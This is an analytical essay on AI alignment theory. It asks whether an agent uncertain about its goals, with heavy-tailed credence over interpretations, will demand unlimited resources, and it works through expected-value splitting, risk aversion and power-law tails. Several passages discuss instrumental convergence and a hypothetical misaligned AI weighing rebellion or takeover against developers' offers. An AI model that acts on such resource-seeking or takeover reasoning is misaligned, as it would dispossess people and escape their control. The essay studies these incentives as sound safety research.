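# Does Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty About Goals Make an Agent Want Unlimited Resources?

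## The argument and what "unbounded demand" can mean

An agent has goal uncertainty when it must act without knowing for certain what it should value. Decision theorists usually picture such an agent as giving a probability to each possible goal and choosing the action that does best on average across them. The idea appears in ethics, where the agent is a person unsure which moral theory is right, and in AI alignment, which tries to make artificial agents pursue the goals people intend. Many people in both fields hope that uncertainty will make an agent cautious, but it could also make the agent go on wanting more resources however much it holds, because it may never have enough to serve all its possible goals.

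Suppose a machine has a budget of $100 million and the instruction "do what is good". "Good" could mean less suffering, more happiness, people getting what they want, or the survival of wild species. A thoughtful machine would also give some small chance to less obvious accounts, such as the welfare of insects or the keeping of promises made to the dead. Each account is a candidate interpretation of the instruction, and the machine's credence in an interpretation is the probability it gives to it. It might give 40 percent to less suffering and a tenth of a percent to keeping promises to the dead. The $100 million has to cover all the interpretations, and a dollar spent on a clinic can't also be spent on a forest.

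A utility function gives every outcome a score, with better outcomes scoring higher. On the suffering interpretation, for example, a plan that frees a thousand people from pain might score 1,000. The expected value of a plan is the average of its scores over all the interpretations, weighted by credence, so a plan that scores 10 on an interpretation with credence 0.4 and zero on all the others has an expected value of 4. Averaging this way requires scores from different interpretations to share one scale, which is a strong assumption. An expected-value maximizer picks the plan with the highest expected value.

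Resources are whatever an agent can turn into things it values, such as matter, energy, computing power or money. The marginal value of a resource is the expected value that one more unit adds. If the agent's best plan has an expected value of 500 with $100 million and 503 with $101 million, the extra million has a marginal value of 3. Returns diminish when each further unit adds less than the one before. For example, the tenth clinic in a district usually saves fewer lives than the first. A goal is satiable if resources beyond some amount add little or nothing to it. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps an ever-growing stock of oxygen canisters. The desire for wealth or a better world is harder to satisfy.

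The remaining term, heavy tail, describes how credence is spread over the whole list of interpretations, ranked from most to least likely. If each interpretation has half the credence of the one above it, all those after the hundredth together hold less than one part in 10^30, and the machine can ignore them. If credence instead falls as the inverse square of the rank, those after the hundredth still hold about 0.6 percent. This is a power law, in which one quantity falls as a fixed power of another, and power laws are the standard example of a heavy tail. In a heavy tail, the low-ranked cases keep a substantial total weight, which shrinks more slowly than any exponential as one moves down the list.

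### Five premises

With these terms, the argument for endless demand runs as follows.

1. The agent maximizes expected value over its candidate interpretations.
2. The interpretations compete for the same resources.
3. Each interpretation has diminishing returns, so the agent splits its resources among many of them.
4. The weight of unlikely or costly interpretations has a heavy tail.
5. The agent has no cheap way to resolve the uncertainty.

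The conclusion is that the agent's demand for resources never stops, or falls only slowly as the agent grows richer.

No single paper makes this argument. Its parts come from alignment theory, decision theory, economics and the ethics of moral uncertainty, and most of the people who wrote them were working on other questions. So the connections between the parts need as much checking as the parts themselves.

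The most familiar part of the argument is its model of the agent as an expected utility maximizer. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines this as an agent with some utility function such that, in any decision, it follows a strategy with at least as high an expected utility as any other available strategy. The definition restricts how the agent chooses means but leaves its final goals open. Tarsney still calls it a substantive assumption, and doubts one popular defense of it, that agents of any other kind expose themselves to sure losses and so die out. *Math for AI safety* (2026) justifies the model on more practical grounds, noting that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so encodes an objective explicitly. The same paper identifies a serious drawback, that the model assumes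 unlimited computing power. This matters more here than in most applications because a real machine cannot list every interpretation of "good", and the ones it never considers are the unlikely ones, to which the argument attributes the lasting demand for resources.

For the splitting of resources there is a rule in Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, under the name "resource balance principle". A rational system divides its resources among its subsystems so that one more unit would contribute equally to expected utility in each; if some subsystem would contribute more, the system gains by shifting resources toward it. Omohundro had memory, hardware and sense organs in mind, but the rule carries over to interpretations. Write pᵢ for the credence in interpretation i, xᵢ for the resources it receives, and uᵢ′(xᵢ) for what one more unit would add by that interpretation's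 own lights. Then for every interpretation that receives anything,

pᵢ · uᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ,

where λ is the marginal value of resources to the agent as a whole. An interpretation whose very first unit would add less than λ gets nothing yet. If returns did not diminish, nothing would ever bring the two sides level, and the whole budget would go to whichever interpretation offered the most expected value per dollar.

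The argument applies only to interpretations that require resources, because only those compete for the money. If being good partly means telling the truth, for example, the machine can do that at little expense, however it spends the rest.

The last two premises give the agent a reason to continue past the likely interpretations. Because the tail is heavy, the less likely interpretations still have substantial total probability after the agent has provided for the likely ones. The uncertainty must also be hard to resolve. If an afternoon of questions to the person who gave the instruction would settle what they meant, the agent would ask them and could then rule out most of the interpretations.

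### Whose uncertainty, and about what

The argument is about an agent that is itself unsure about its goals. Writers on AI use "goal uncertainty" more loosely, for at least four conditions that lead to different behavior.

The simplest of them is doubt about which goal is the true one. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) models an agent with a probability distribution over different values, which it updates as new information comes in. LessWrong's reference entry *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. That agent has a reason to study political history. An agent tends to resolve this kind of doubt, because the more depends on the answer, the more resources it will use to find it. Its demand stays unbounded only where finding the answer takes a lot of resources or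 time.

A goal may also be vague in a way that no evidence could resolve. In a second case from *Moral uncertainty*, the right utility function depends on a fair quantum coin that someone flipped in a sealed box and then destroyed, so no observation could show how it landed. The agent will behave as if it had one fixed utility function, a blend of the two, and the entry concludes that unresolvable uncertainty does not function as uncertainty. The arithmetic of splitting stays the same, with the blend's weights in place of credences, but the agent has nothing left to investigate. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) considers representing uncertain objectives either as probability distributions over complete rankings of outcomes or, more radically, as partially ordered preferences, in which some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. An agent with partially ordered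 preferences might rank the clinic neither above, below, nor level with the forest. It would have no single expected value to maximize, so the argument does not apply without a further rule for choosing.

Other agents hold many goals at once and have no doubt about any of them. *Can the AI be satisfied* describes AIs this way, as bundles of "myriad complex preferences", and argues that a single insatiable preference makes the whole bundle insatiable. The weights in the bundle measure how much the agent cares about each goal, not how likely the goal is to be correct. The sum this agent maximizes has the same form as the uncertain agent's, but no discovery about the world or answer from a human would give it a reason to drop a goal.

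Finally, the ignorance may belong to someone other than the agent. Tarsney represents an outsider's ignorance of an agent's goals by a randomly generated utility function, where any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, discuss whose uncertainty a probability distribution over reward functions expresses. They note that it is commonly read as the agent's, but they prefer to read it as the designer's. Their designers could write down their own preferences given enough time, but have had almost none, so they do not know which specification would capture those preferences. The paper calls this "specification uncertainty". Neither kind of outsider's ignorance gives the agent any reason to divide its budget. A machine that is certain it should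 make paperclips puts its whole budget into paperclips, however uncertain its engineers are. The theorems about randomly drawn goals therefore need care, since a random draw can represent an observer's ignorance as easily as the agent's.

### What uncertainty adds to an older claim

The best-known argument that machines will seek resources starts from an outsider's ignorance of their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007, published 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. His later post *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a chess system, which should try to get more resources if they help it play better. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, including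 acquiring resources, help with so wide a range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The thesis has critics, including Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*, but its more modest claim that resources are useful for most goals is hard to dispute.

That claim takes goals one at a time, and a single goal can be small. Uncertainty could turn small goals into a large demand. Suppose $10 million would fully satisfy any one interpretation of "good". An agent certain of one interpretation would want no more than that. An agent unsure among a thousand could spend $100 million on the ten most promising, or $1 billion on the hundred most promising, and still have nine hundred left. How much it would care about those nine hundred depends on how much total credence it gives them, which is why the heavy tail matters so much.

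Uncertainty may also give an agent a reason to hold resources before it has settled what they are for. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a philosophically competent AI should have moral uncertainty and keep its own options open instead of blindly serving human interests. A commenter replied that this treats an AI as a natural agent, when developers might have one system do philosophy and others act. The reply is fair, because the argument for unbounded demand is about agents that combine uncertainty about goals with control over resources, and developers don't have to build such agents.

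### Three strengths of demand

"Unbounded demand" can mean at least three things. The weakest is non-satiation, which means that more resources are always at least slightly better. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, argues that an agent will use every joule of energy it can reach if, for every plan, there is a better one that uses one more joule. Very modest goals can meet this condition. An agent that wants a button to stay pressed can use the mass-energy of another star to raise the probability from 0.999 to 0.9999. Bostrom's example is an agent that aims to make 32 paperclips, which could count them and test them repeatedly, with a smaller gain in confidence each time.

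In the middle sense, demand falls slowly. The marginal value of resources declines only as a power law, in proportion to R^(−η), where R is the amount the agent holds. The exponent η is the agent's relative risk aversion, which measures how sharply its returns diminish. At η = 0 they do not diminish. If the agent's resources grow tenfold, the value it places on the next unit falls to a tenth at η = 1 (logarithmic utility) and to a hundredth at η = 2.

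In the strongest sense, unbounded demand means that the agent would stake everything it has on any chance of winning, however small, if the prize were large enough. This requires a utility function with no ceiling. If utility has a ceiling M and losing everything is worth zero, an agent whose present holdings are worth V turns down every gamble whose chance of success is below V/M, however large the prize. Demand that falls slowly, as a power law, does not guarantee this willingness to gamble, because utility grows without limit when η is 1 or less but has a ceiling when η is above 1.

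Most of the danger to people who hold resources comes from the stronger forms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that writers often run together: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad remarks that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Non-satiation supports only the first claim, that power would be useful, because it does not determine what an agent would give up or risk for the next unit.

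Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It considers a misaligned AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. If the AI's utility rises linearly with resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Suppose instead that the AI has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function 1 − e^(−αw) over wealth w in dollars and α = 0.01. This AI is never satiated, because its utility always rises with wealth, but that utility quickly approaches a ceiling. An offer worth $394, or about 10 cents a day, is therefore enough to keep it from rebelling, even if it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that the developers will keep their word.

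Power laws lie between these extremes. The figures below come from textbook formulas, not a published source. In every row, more money is always better, and the first dollar is worth the same to each agent. In every row but the last, the value of a further dollar begins to fall noticeably at around $100. The second column gives the sure payment that an agent would accept in place of a 50 percent chance of $10^30 and otherwise nothing. The other two columns give how much money the agent has when it stops acquiring more, if each further dollar costs it some fraction of what its first dollar was worth.

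| How marginal value falls | Sure payment in place of the gamble | Stops at, if cost is 1/1,000 | Stops at, if cost is 1/1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially (CARA, α = 0.01) | $69 | $690 | $2,070 |
| Power law, η = 2 | $100 | $3,060 | $3.2 million |
| Power law, η = 1 | $10^16 | $100,000 | $100 billion |
| Not at all (η = 0) | $5 × 10^29 | never | never |

The agent with η = 2 would take a hundred dollars over a gamble for the universe, so it poses nearly as little risk of rebellion as the CARA agent. But if resources become a million times cheaper to take, it wants a thousand times as much, while the amount at which the CARA agent stops only triples. Slowly falling demand can therefore make even an agent that avoids gambles dangerous when resources become cheap to take. An agent willing to gamble is dangerous even when taking them is risky.

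This reasoning does not apply when an agent gives up nothing by taking resources. Every agent in the table then takes everything, and non-satiation is enough. Bostrom includes this condition in his example of the 32 paperclips, where the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost". He also expects expanding into space to require fewer and fewer resources as self-reproducing probes become possible, so it might be worthwhile even with steeply declining returns. *Can the AI be satisfied* argues similarly that a powerful AI would give up a little by leaving people on Earth alone, and would need a reason to do so.

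An agent told to do what is good probably has such a reason on its list. It will give some credence to interpretations on which robbing or killing people is very bad, and these lower the expected value of taking resources. How well this protects people depends on how much credence the agent gives those interpretations and how slowly the value of one more unit of resources falls.

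## When an uncertain agent splits its resources, and whether small shares raise demand

An agent that is unsure of its goal doesn't necessarily split its budget. Take the machine with $100 million again, and suppose returns never diminish, so each million dollars adds 10 points on the suffering interpretation, 12 on happiness and 15 on wild species. If the machine's credences in these are 40, 30 and 20 percent, a million spent on suffering has an expected value of 4, against 3.6 for happiness and 3 for wild species. The first million should therefore go to suffering. Spending it doesn't change these figures, so the other $99 million should go there too. That plan has an expected value of 400, while an even three-way split has about 353.

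This follows from a general theorem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a paper on inferring goals from behavior, extends a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir and proves that maximizing expected return over many possible reward functions is equivalent to maximizing return under their average. So an uncertain agent that can learn nothing further acts on a single averaged goal, as in the case of the coin in the sealed box.

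The machine in this example wants money without limit because its returns are linear. Uncertainty only weakens this demand, because a machine certain of the suffering interpretation would also want unlimited money and would value each extra million at 10 instead of 4. No interpretation gets a small share, because the machine spends everything on one of them.

Many people find this all-or-nothing behavior alarming, especially when the credences are close. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, defends it with an example. A robot on a row of three squares can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One candidate reward function gives a point for every turn in the left square, and the other gives a point for every turn in the right square. The robot assigns the left-hand function a probability of 50.1 percent and has no way to find out more. Its best policy is to go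 left and stay there forever, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the right-hand function irrelevant to its behavior. This looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it.

Armstrong claims that even an agent devoted to the right-hand reward would endorse this policy in advance. Suppose that agent thinks either function is equally likely to turn out more probable. If the robot commits to the leader, the agent has an even chance of getting a point every turn, or half a point per turn on average. If the robot shuttles back and forth, it spends half its time in the center, and the agent gets a point on only one turn in four. Longer stays at each end would reduce the time lost in the center, but they would never make sharing better than committing. The agent objects only once it learns that its own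 reward is the one with 49.9 percent probability.

The defense depends on that symmetry, and Armstrong doubts that it holds in practice. A learning process that penalizes complexity will tend to give the ideal reward function a lower probability than simpler substitutes, so anyone who cares about the ideal function should expect to lose. He also thinks human values are not linear, so a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both.

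His next version of the robot therefore has diminishing returns. After n turns in a square, the next turn there pays 1/(log n + 1) on that square's reward function. The decline is very gentle. With natural logarithms, the payment is still about an eighth of a point after a thousand turns and a fifteenth after a million. Yet the best policy now visits both squares infinitely often, for any credences above zero. (The robot needs a discount rate, a slight preference for earlier rewards, or it has no best policy at all.)

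"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. If the credences were 99 percent and 1 percent, crossing would be worthwhile only once the expected reward on the left fell to about a hundredth of a point, which would take more than 10^42 turns. So the third premise, that the agent splits its resources among many interpretations, requires returns to diminish fast enough that an agent with a realistic budget puts resources into interpretations other than its favorite.

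### The optimal split

A standard family of utility functions makes the speed of diminishing returns adjustable. If interpretation i receives resources xᵢ, let its utility be xᵢ^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln xᵢ when η = 1. The next unit is then worth xᵢ^(−η), where η is the relative risk aversion from before. Omohundro's resource balance principle now gives

pᵢ · xᵢ^(−η) = λ, and so xᵢ = (pᵢ/λ)^(1/η).

The amounts must add up to the budget R, which determines λ. Solving gives each interpretation's share and the marginal value of the budget:

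xᵢ/R = pᵢ^(1/η) / Σ pⱼ^(1/η)

λ = (Σ pⱼ^(1/η))^η · R^(−η)

Every interpretation with any credence gets something, because with these utility functions the very first unit is enormously valuable.

*Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) derives the same split for a gambler who bets all her money on a horse race. The horses correspond to the interpretations, and their chances of winning correspond to the credences. With equal odds on every horse, her stakes are proportional to p^(1/η). At η = 1 they equal the probabilities, a strategy known as Kelly betting. At η = 0 she puts everything on one horse, as the linear robot does with its interpretations. As η grows without limit, her stakes approach a split that leaves her with the same amount whichever horse wins.

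The odds in this model correspond to how much good a dollar buys, so the model also applies to another of Armstrong's worries. He argues that an agent unsure of its goal will put its effort into interpretations that are easy to satisfy and neglect difficult ones, which may include the right one. In the formula of Bleuler and colleagues, a horse with odds o gets a stake proportional to p^(1/η) · o^((1−η)/η). When η is below 1, meaning that returns diminish slowly, the agent favors interpretations where a dollar buys more, and Armstrong's worry applies. At η = 1, the price doesn't affect the shares. Above η = 1, the agent spends more on the expensive interpretations. At η = 2, for example, an interpretation that costs four times as much as an equally likely rival gets twice the money.

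### When small shares raise demand

If there are N equally likely interpretations, each gets 1/N of the budget and the formula for marginal value reduces to

λ = N^(η−1) · R^(−η).

An agent certain of one interpretation has λ = R^(−η), so uncertainty multiplies the marginal value of resources by N^(η−1). Each interpretation gets only 1/N of the resources, which makes a further unit N^η times as valuable if that interpretation is right. But the chance that it is right is only 1/N, so the two effects cancel when η = 1.

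The table, calculated from the formulas above, compares uncertain agents with an agent that has the same budget and no uncertainty. A figure of 10 means the uncertain agent values one more unit of resources ten times as highly as the certain agent does.

| η | Likelier interpretation's share, credences 80% and 20% | Marginal value, credences 80% and 20% | Marginal value, 10 equally likely | Marginal value, 1,000 equally likely |
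|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.8 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 61% | 3.5 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

When returns are logarithmic, an agent with a thousand equally likely interpretations gives each a thousandth of its budget, but it wants more resources exactly as much as an agent with no doubts. Its expected utility is ln R − H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of its credences, a measure of how spread out they are. H is about 2.3 with ten equally likely interpretations and about 6.9 with a thousand. Uncertainty lowers expected utility by this fixed amount however rich the agent is, so it doesn't change how much another dollar would add. Small shares therefore raise demand only if returns diminish faster than logarithmically.

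Even then, the agent's demand grows less than the table might suggest. If each further unit has a fixed cost, an agent with N equally likely interpretations stops acquiring at N^(1−1/η) times the amount it would with one. At η = 2, that is about 3 times as much for ten interpretations and 32 times for a thousand. The multiple approaches N only when returns diminish very steeply.

Below the dividing line, an agent can spread its resources thinly and value extra resources less as a result. Armstrong's earlier post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has an example with square-root returns (η = 0.5). An agent has 1,000 units to invest in 1,005 variables, and the value of each variable is the square root of the units invested in it. The agent knows five variables that humans care about. Humans also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which. If it maximizes the average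 of the variables that matter, an unknown variable counts for a tenth as much as a known one and gets a hundredth as many units. Ignoring a complication in which some variables need 40 times as many units, each known variable gets about 67 units and each unknown one gets about two-thirds of a unit. By the same formula, an agent that knew which 100 mattered would value an extra unit about 2.6 times as highly.

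Armstrong then makes the agent more careful by having it maximize the lowest of the variables that matter. If all the variables take the same resources to raise, the agent has to raise all 1,005 together, spending about one unit on each. He thinks this is much closer to what people would want from an agent that knows human value is fragile. But this agent doesn't want extra resources more than an informed agent does either. The informed agent would spread the same budget over only 105 variables, and an extra unit would raise their common level about three times as much. The lowest value still grows as the square root of the budget, so covering every variable does not move the agent across the dividing line.

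If goals are satiable, uncertainty about them can raise or lower an agent's demand for resources, depending on how much the agent already has. Take the CARA utility function with α = 1, which is 1 − e^(−x). An agent with R units that is certain of one interpretation of its goal values the next unit at e^(−R). If it has ten equally likely interpretations, it gives each R/10 and values the next unit at e^(−R/10)/10. The two values are equal when 0.9R = ln 10, at a budget of about 2.6 units. An agent with one unit values the next at 0.37 if it is certain and 0.09 if it is unsure. With ten units, the certain agent has almost everything it wants and values the next unit at 0.000045, while the uncertain agent values it at 0.037, about 800 times as much.

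The reason is that a satiable goal is nearly linear when an agent has very few resources. With N equally likely interpretations that share a utility function u, uncertainty raises the marginal value of resources whenever x·u′(x) is larger at x = R/N than at x = R. That product rises with x for linear goals, stays constant for logarithmic ones, and eventually shrinks toward zero for goals that level off. Uncertainty therefore raises demand most when an agent has many resources and each of its possible goals needs few.

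Splitting resources among finitely many interpretations still doesn't make demand unlimited. With ten equally likely interpretations, the CARA agent from the earlier table would stop acquiring at about $4,600 instead of $690 at the higher cost, and at about $18,400 instead of $2,070 at the lower one. Ten interpretations can raise this agent's demand by at most a factor of ten. With power-law returns, any finite number of interpretations changes only the constant multiplying marginal value, which still falls as R^(−η). Changing how fast demand falls would take infinitely many interpretations.

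### Interpretations with different returns

So far, every interpretation has had the same kind of returns. Real candidates for "good" probably differ in this, and uncertainty can then raise demand in a way unrelated to small shares. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to an interpretation with η = 2 and one with η = 0.5. Setting their marginal values equal shows that the second should receive the fourth power of what the first receives. When the first has 10 units, the second has 10,000, and the next unit is worth 0.005. An agent with the same budget that was certain of the first interpretation would value that unit at a hundred-millionth, so uncertainty has raised demand by a factor of about 500,000. Compared with an agent certain of the second, however, uncertainty has halved demand.

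The demand for more resources in this example comes from a single interpretation, even if the agent gives it only a little credence. If an agent gives credence p to an interpretation on which every unit adds one point forever, the marginal value of its resources never drops below p. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* raised this worry, saying that functions with slowly diminishing returns would dominate any average over candidates. A reply proposed rescaling them, but multiplying a linear function by a small constant only delays the point at which it dominates.

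In *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Forethought expects people to behave similarly if superintelligent AI makes them extremely wealthy. They would quickly satisfy the preferences that have diminishing returns, then spend most of their money on whatever linear preferences they had. Today, though, Forethought notes that people who learn some charities do far more good per dollar rarely move much money toward them, as if they devoted a fixed fraction of their budget to each kind of good regardless of price. A logarithmic agent divides its money this way, and uncertainty leaves its demand unchanged. But because this evidence concerns how people divide money between private aims and widely shared ones, it is weak evidence of how an agent unsure what "good" means would weigh one account against another.

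### Outcomes that serve several interpretations

The argument's second premise is that interpretations compete for the same resources. If one outcome can satisfy several of them at once, the agent does not need to split its resources among them.

Armstrong shows this by giving the robot more squares. One adds 0.7 points per turn to the left-hand function and 0.5 to the right-hand one, and another does the reverse. With credences of 50.1 percent in the left-hand function and 49.9 percent in the right-hand one, the robot goes to the first of these squares and stays, because its expected score is 0.60 per turn, against 0.501 for the plain left square. Returns are linear and the robot never divides its time, yet each function reaches at least half its maximum score. A robot that considered only its most likely interpretation would stand in the plain left square instead.

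An outcome can also be good under one interpretation and bad under another. In another variant, one square gives 1.5 under the left-hand reward function and −0.1 under the right-hand one, and its mirror image does the opposite. The robot settles on the square that favors the left-hand function, which gives an expected 0.70 per turn but does active harm by the standards of the right-hand function. An agent devoted to the right-hand reward would still have agreed to this arrangement in advance, because an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 is better than an even chance of 1 or 0.

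The shape of the Pareto boundary captures these differences. The boundary is the set of policies that do as well as possible on one interpretation for a given result on the other. If it bulges outward when plotted with one interpretation on each axis, a middle policy serves both well and a small error in the credences does little harm. If it is flat, a small error can move the agent from one end to the other. Diminishing returns produce a bulge even without overlap. Dividing one unit of resources between two interpretations traces a straight line if both have linear returns, and a quarter circle if both have square-root returns.

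*Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* examines how often good compromises exist, using simulated options scored on two scales, such as the popularity of a project to help wild animals and its effectiveness. When both scores follow a normal distribution, the boundary of the set of options bulges outward, and some options do well on both scales. When both follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few options score far above the rest, the boundary bends inward, and the best options do well on only one scale. This favors the second premise, because an agent that wants to serve several interpretations would then have to fund a separate option for each. But the result assumes that value is proportional to the score. The logarithm of a lognormal score follows a normal distribution, so for an agent with logarithmic returns the boundary bulges outward again.

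The formula for splitting also covers overlap. Suppose that one use of the budget serves each of N equally likely interpretations as well as a fraction h of the budget would if spent on that interpretation alone. The marginal value of resources is then h^(1−η) · R^(−η). Even splitting without overlap gives h = 1/N, while perfect overlap gives h = 1 and the agent behaves as if it had no doubts. With ten interpretations and η = 2, raising h from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the multiplier h^(1−η) from 10 to 2. When η is below 1, overlap instead raises demand back toward that of an agent with no doubts.

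Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* calls such outcomes "hybrid goods". For example, a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise might nearly satisfy both people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom. The essay is about bargaining between people with different values, but the same arithmetic applies to one agent with several interpretations of its goal. Forethought doubts that hybrids would help much between views that are linear in resources, because the most efficient way to satisfy each view is likely to be very specific. Similar views can be harder to combine than distant ones. Two people who both value worship but believe in different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

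The number of interpretations also matters. With two, a perfect hybrid is only twice as good as an even split. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by a hundred standards at once, which Forethought does not expect to exist in most cases. It is more hopeful about goods that everyone values a little. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, and each values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a good they all share. If everyone switches to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something a thousandth as valuable, which is a thousandfold gain. Likewise, an agent unsure among a million linear interpretations should choose an outcome that every interpretation rates a thousandth as highly as its favorite, rather than pursue any of the favorites. Unlike the people in the example, a single agent doesn't need a way to stop free riders.

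When interpretations of a goal oppose each other, more resources may be worth very little. Armstrong's example contrasts the wish to keep people happy with negative utilitarianism, the view that ethics is about reducing suffering. A machine might be 51 percent confident that a larger population is good and 49 percent confident that it is equally bad. It would then value another million dollars for enlarging the population a fiftieth as much as a machine certain that a larger population is good.

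## How the tail of unlikely interpretations sets the demand for resources

Uncertainty can change how fast demand falls only if the list of interpretations is endless, or at least too long to finish. The effect then depends on how quickly credence shrinks along the list.

To isolate that effect, suppose that every interpretation is small, meaning that one unit of resources, say $10 million, satisfies it completely and more money adds nothing. Satisfying an interpretation earns one point if it is the right one. An agent certain of its goal would want only one unit. An uncertain agent funds the interpretations from highest credence to lowest. After n units, its expected utility is the total credence of the first n interpretations. The most it could still gain, called the unmet share, is the total credence of all the others. The next unit raises expected utility by the credence of the next interpretation.

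The table gives the unmet share for four lists of credences, calculated directly from this model. In the last two lists, the credence of the i-th interpretation is proportional to i^(−s). Here s must be above 1, because otherwise the credences would add up to infinity instead of 1.

| Credences | Unmet after 10 units | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equally likely | 99% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
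| Each half the one before | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Power law, s = 2 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.00006% |
| Power law, s = 1.1 | 75% | 60% | 47% | 24% |

If each interpretation takes one unit of resources to satisfy, an agent with a thousand equally likely interpretations values the first thousand units equally and wants no more after that. If each interpretation is half as likely as the one before, the list is infinite and the agent always wants more, but ten units cover 99.9 percent of its credence. Under a power law, where the kth interpretation has credence proportional to 1/k^s, demand depends on s. At s = 2, ten times the resources cuts the uncovered share of credence to about a tenth. At s = 1.1, the agent needs about 580 units to cover half its credence and about 6 × 10^19 to cover 99 percent.

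In both power-law cases, the value of the next unit falls as n^(−s), so relative risk aversion η equals s. This is slowly falling demand, the middle sense of "unbounded". An agent whose candidate goals are all small and satiable can therefore behave like an agent with a single goal whose returns diminish slowly.

The difference is clearest when the agent loses very little by acquiring each unit. Suppose it loses a ten-thousandth of a point per unit. It stops at 13 units if its credences halve, at 77 if s = 2, and at about 500 if s = 1.1. If the loss falls to a billionth of a point, these stopping points rise to 29, about 25,000 and about 18 million units.

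### A ceiling on the total

The agent can never earn more than one point in total, however long the list is. One objection is that the last gains are too small to matter. At s = 2, an agent with a million units values the next one at about 6 × 10^−13 of a point, which hardly seems worth fighting over.

The objection is right about gambling. Because utility has a ceiling, no version of this model produces an unlimited willingness to gamble, which is the strongest kind of unbounded demand. With ten units and s = 2, an agent already has 94 percent of the utility it could ever gain, so it would refuse to stake those units on a coin flip whatever the prize. A slower decline makes the agent more willing to gamble. With s = 1.1, the same ten units give it only 25 percent of the possible total, and it would stake them all on a coin flip for about 660 units.

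The objection is weaker as a reason to expect modest behavior. A tiny gain is enough to motivate an agent that gives up even less to get it. At s = 1.1, the remaining gains also aren't tiny in total, though they are spread over a huge number of interpretations.

The resources within any agent's reach are finite, but an agent that runs out of resources before it runs out of uses for them has taken everything, which is the outcome people worry about. If each interpretation needed a whole star system, the Milky Way, which has at least a hundred billion stars, would leave interpretations with about 7.5 percent of the total probability unmet at s = 1.1, and less than a hundred-billionth at s = 2.

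*What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a fire insurer whose claims follow a power law with a tail so heavy that its expected loss is infinite. Several commenters replied that real tails stop somewhere, since an insurer can never owe more than the sum of its policies. The author agreed about single giant events, but said that long-tail problems mostly come from huge numbers of unrelated rare events, each with bounded consequences. The one-unit model has this second kind of tail. Because every interpretation is already small, the tail can be shortened only by limiting the number of interpretations, not by capping the size of each.

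### The same pattern in economics

Economists have a nearly identical model of shoppers. In *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall described an "endless variety of wants, but there is a limit to each separate want". Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) expressed the idea mathematically in *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization*. Once their consumers have enough food, they buy manufactured goods, and one unit of each good satiates them. The q-th good has marginal utility 1/q. Consumers buy goods in order of marginal utility per unit of price, so the rich own everything the poor own and other goods as well. Utility rises as the logarithm of the number of goods, even though no consumer wants a second unit of any of them.

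That result is the case s = 1, which the uncertain agent can approach but never reach, because its weights are probabilities and the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite sum. These weights can still measure how much a shopper cares about each good. If an agent cares about many things rather than being unsure of its goal, its weights can fall as slowly as one likes, and its total utility may then have no ceiling.

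The pattern also holds when goals don't switch off abruptly after one unit, as Foellmi and Zweimüller (2008) show in *Structural change, Engel's consumption cycles and Kaldor's facts of economic growth*. Their consumers get less from each further unit of a good until they reach a saturation point, and the weight of the i-th good is i^(−γ). When all prices are equal, a consumer who spends E in total has utility proportional to E^(1−γ)/(1−γ), the standard function with a relative risk aversion of γ. Foellmi and Zweimüller also report that the power-law weights are essential but the exact shape of the satiable wants is not.

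The paper's proof covers exponents between 0 and 1, but credences need an exponent above 1. The proof is limited to that range because it treats goods as a continuum starting at zero, where a steeper weighting would make utility infinite at the top of the list. If the list starts at 1 instead, the same steps give marginal value falling as E^(−γ) for larger exponents too. This extension is a short calculation that is not in the paper.

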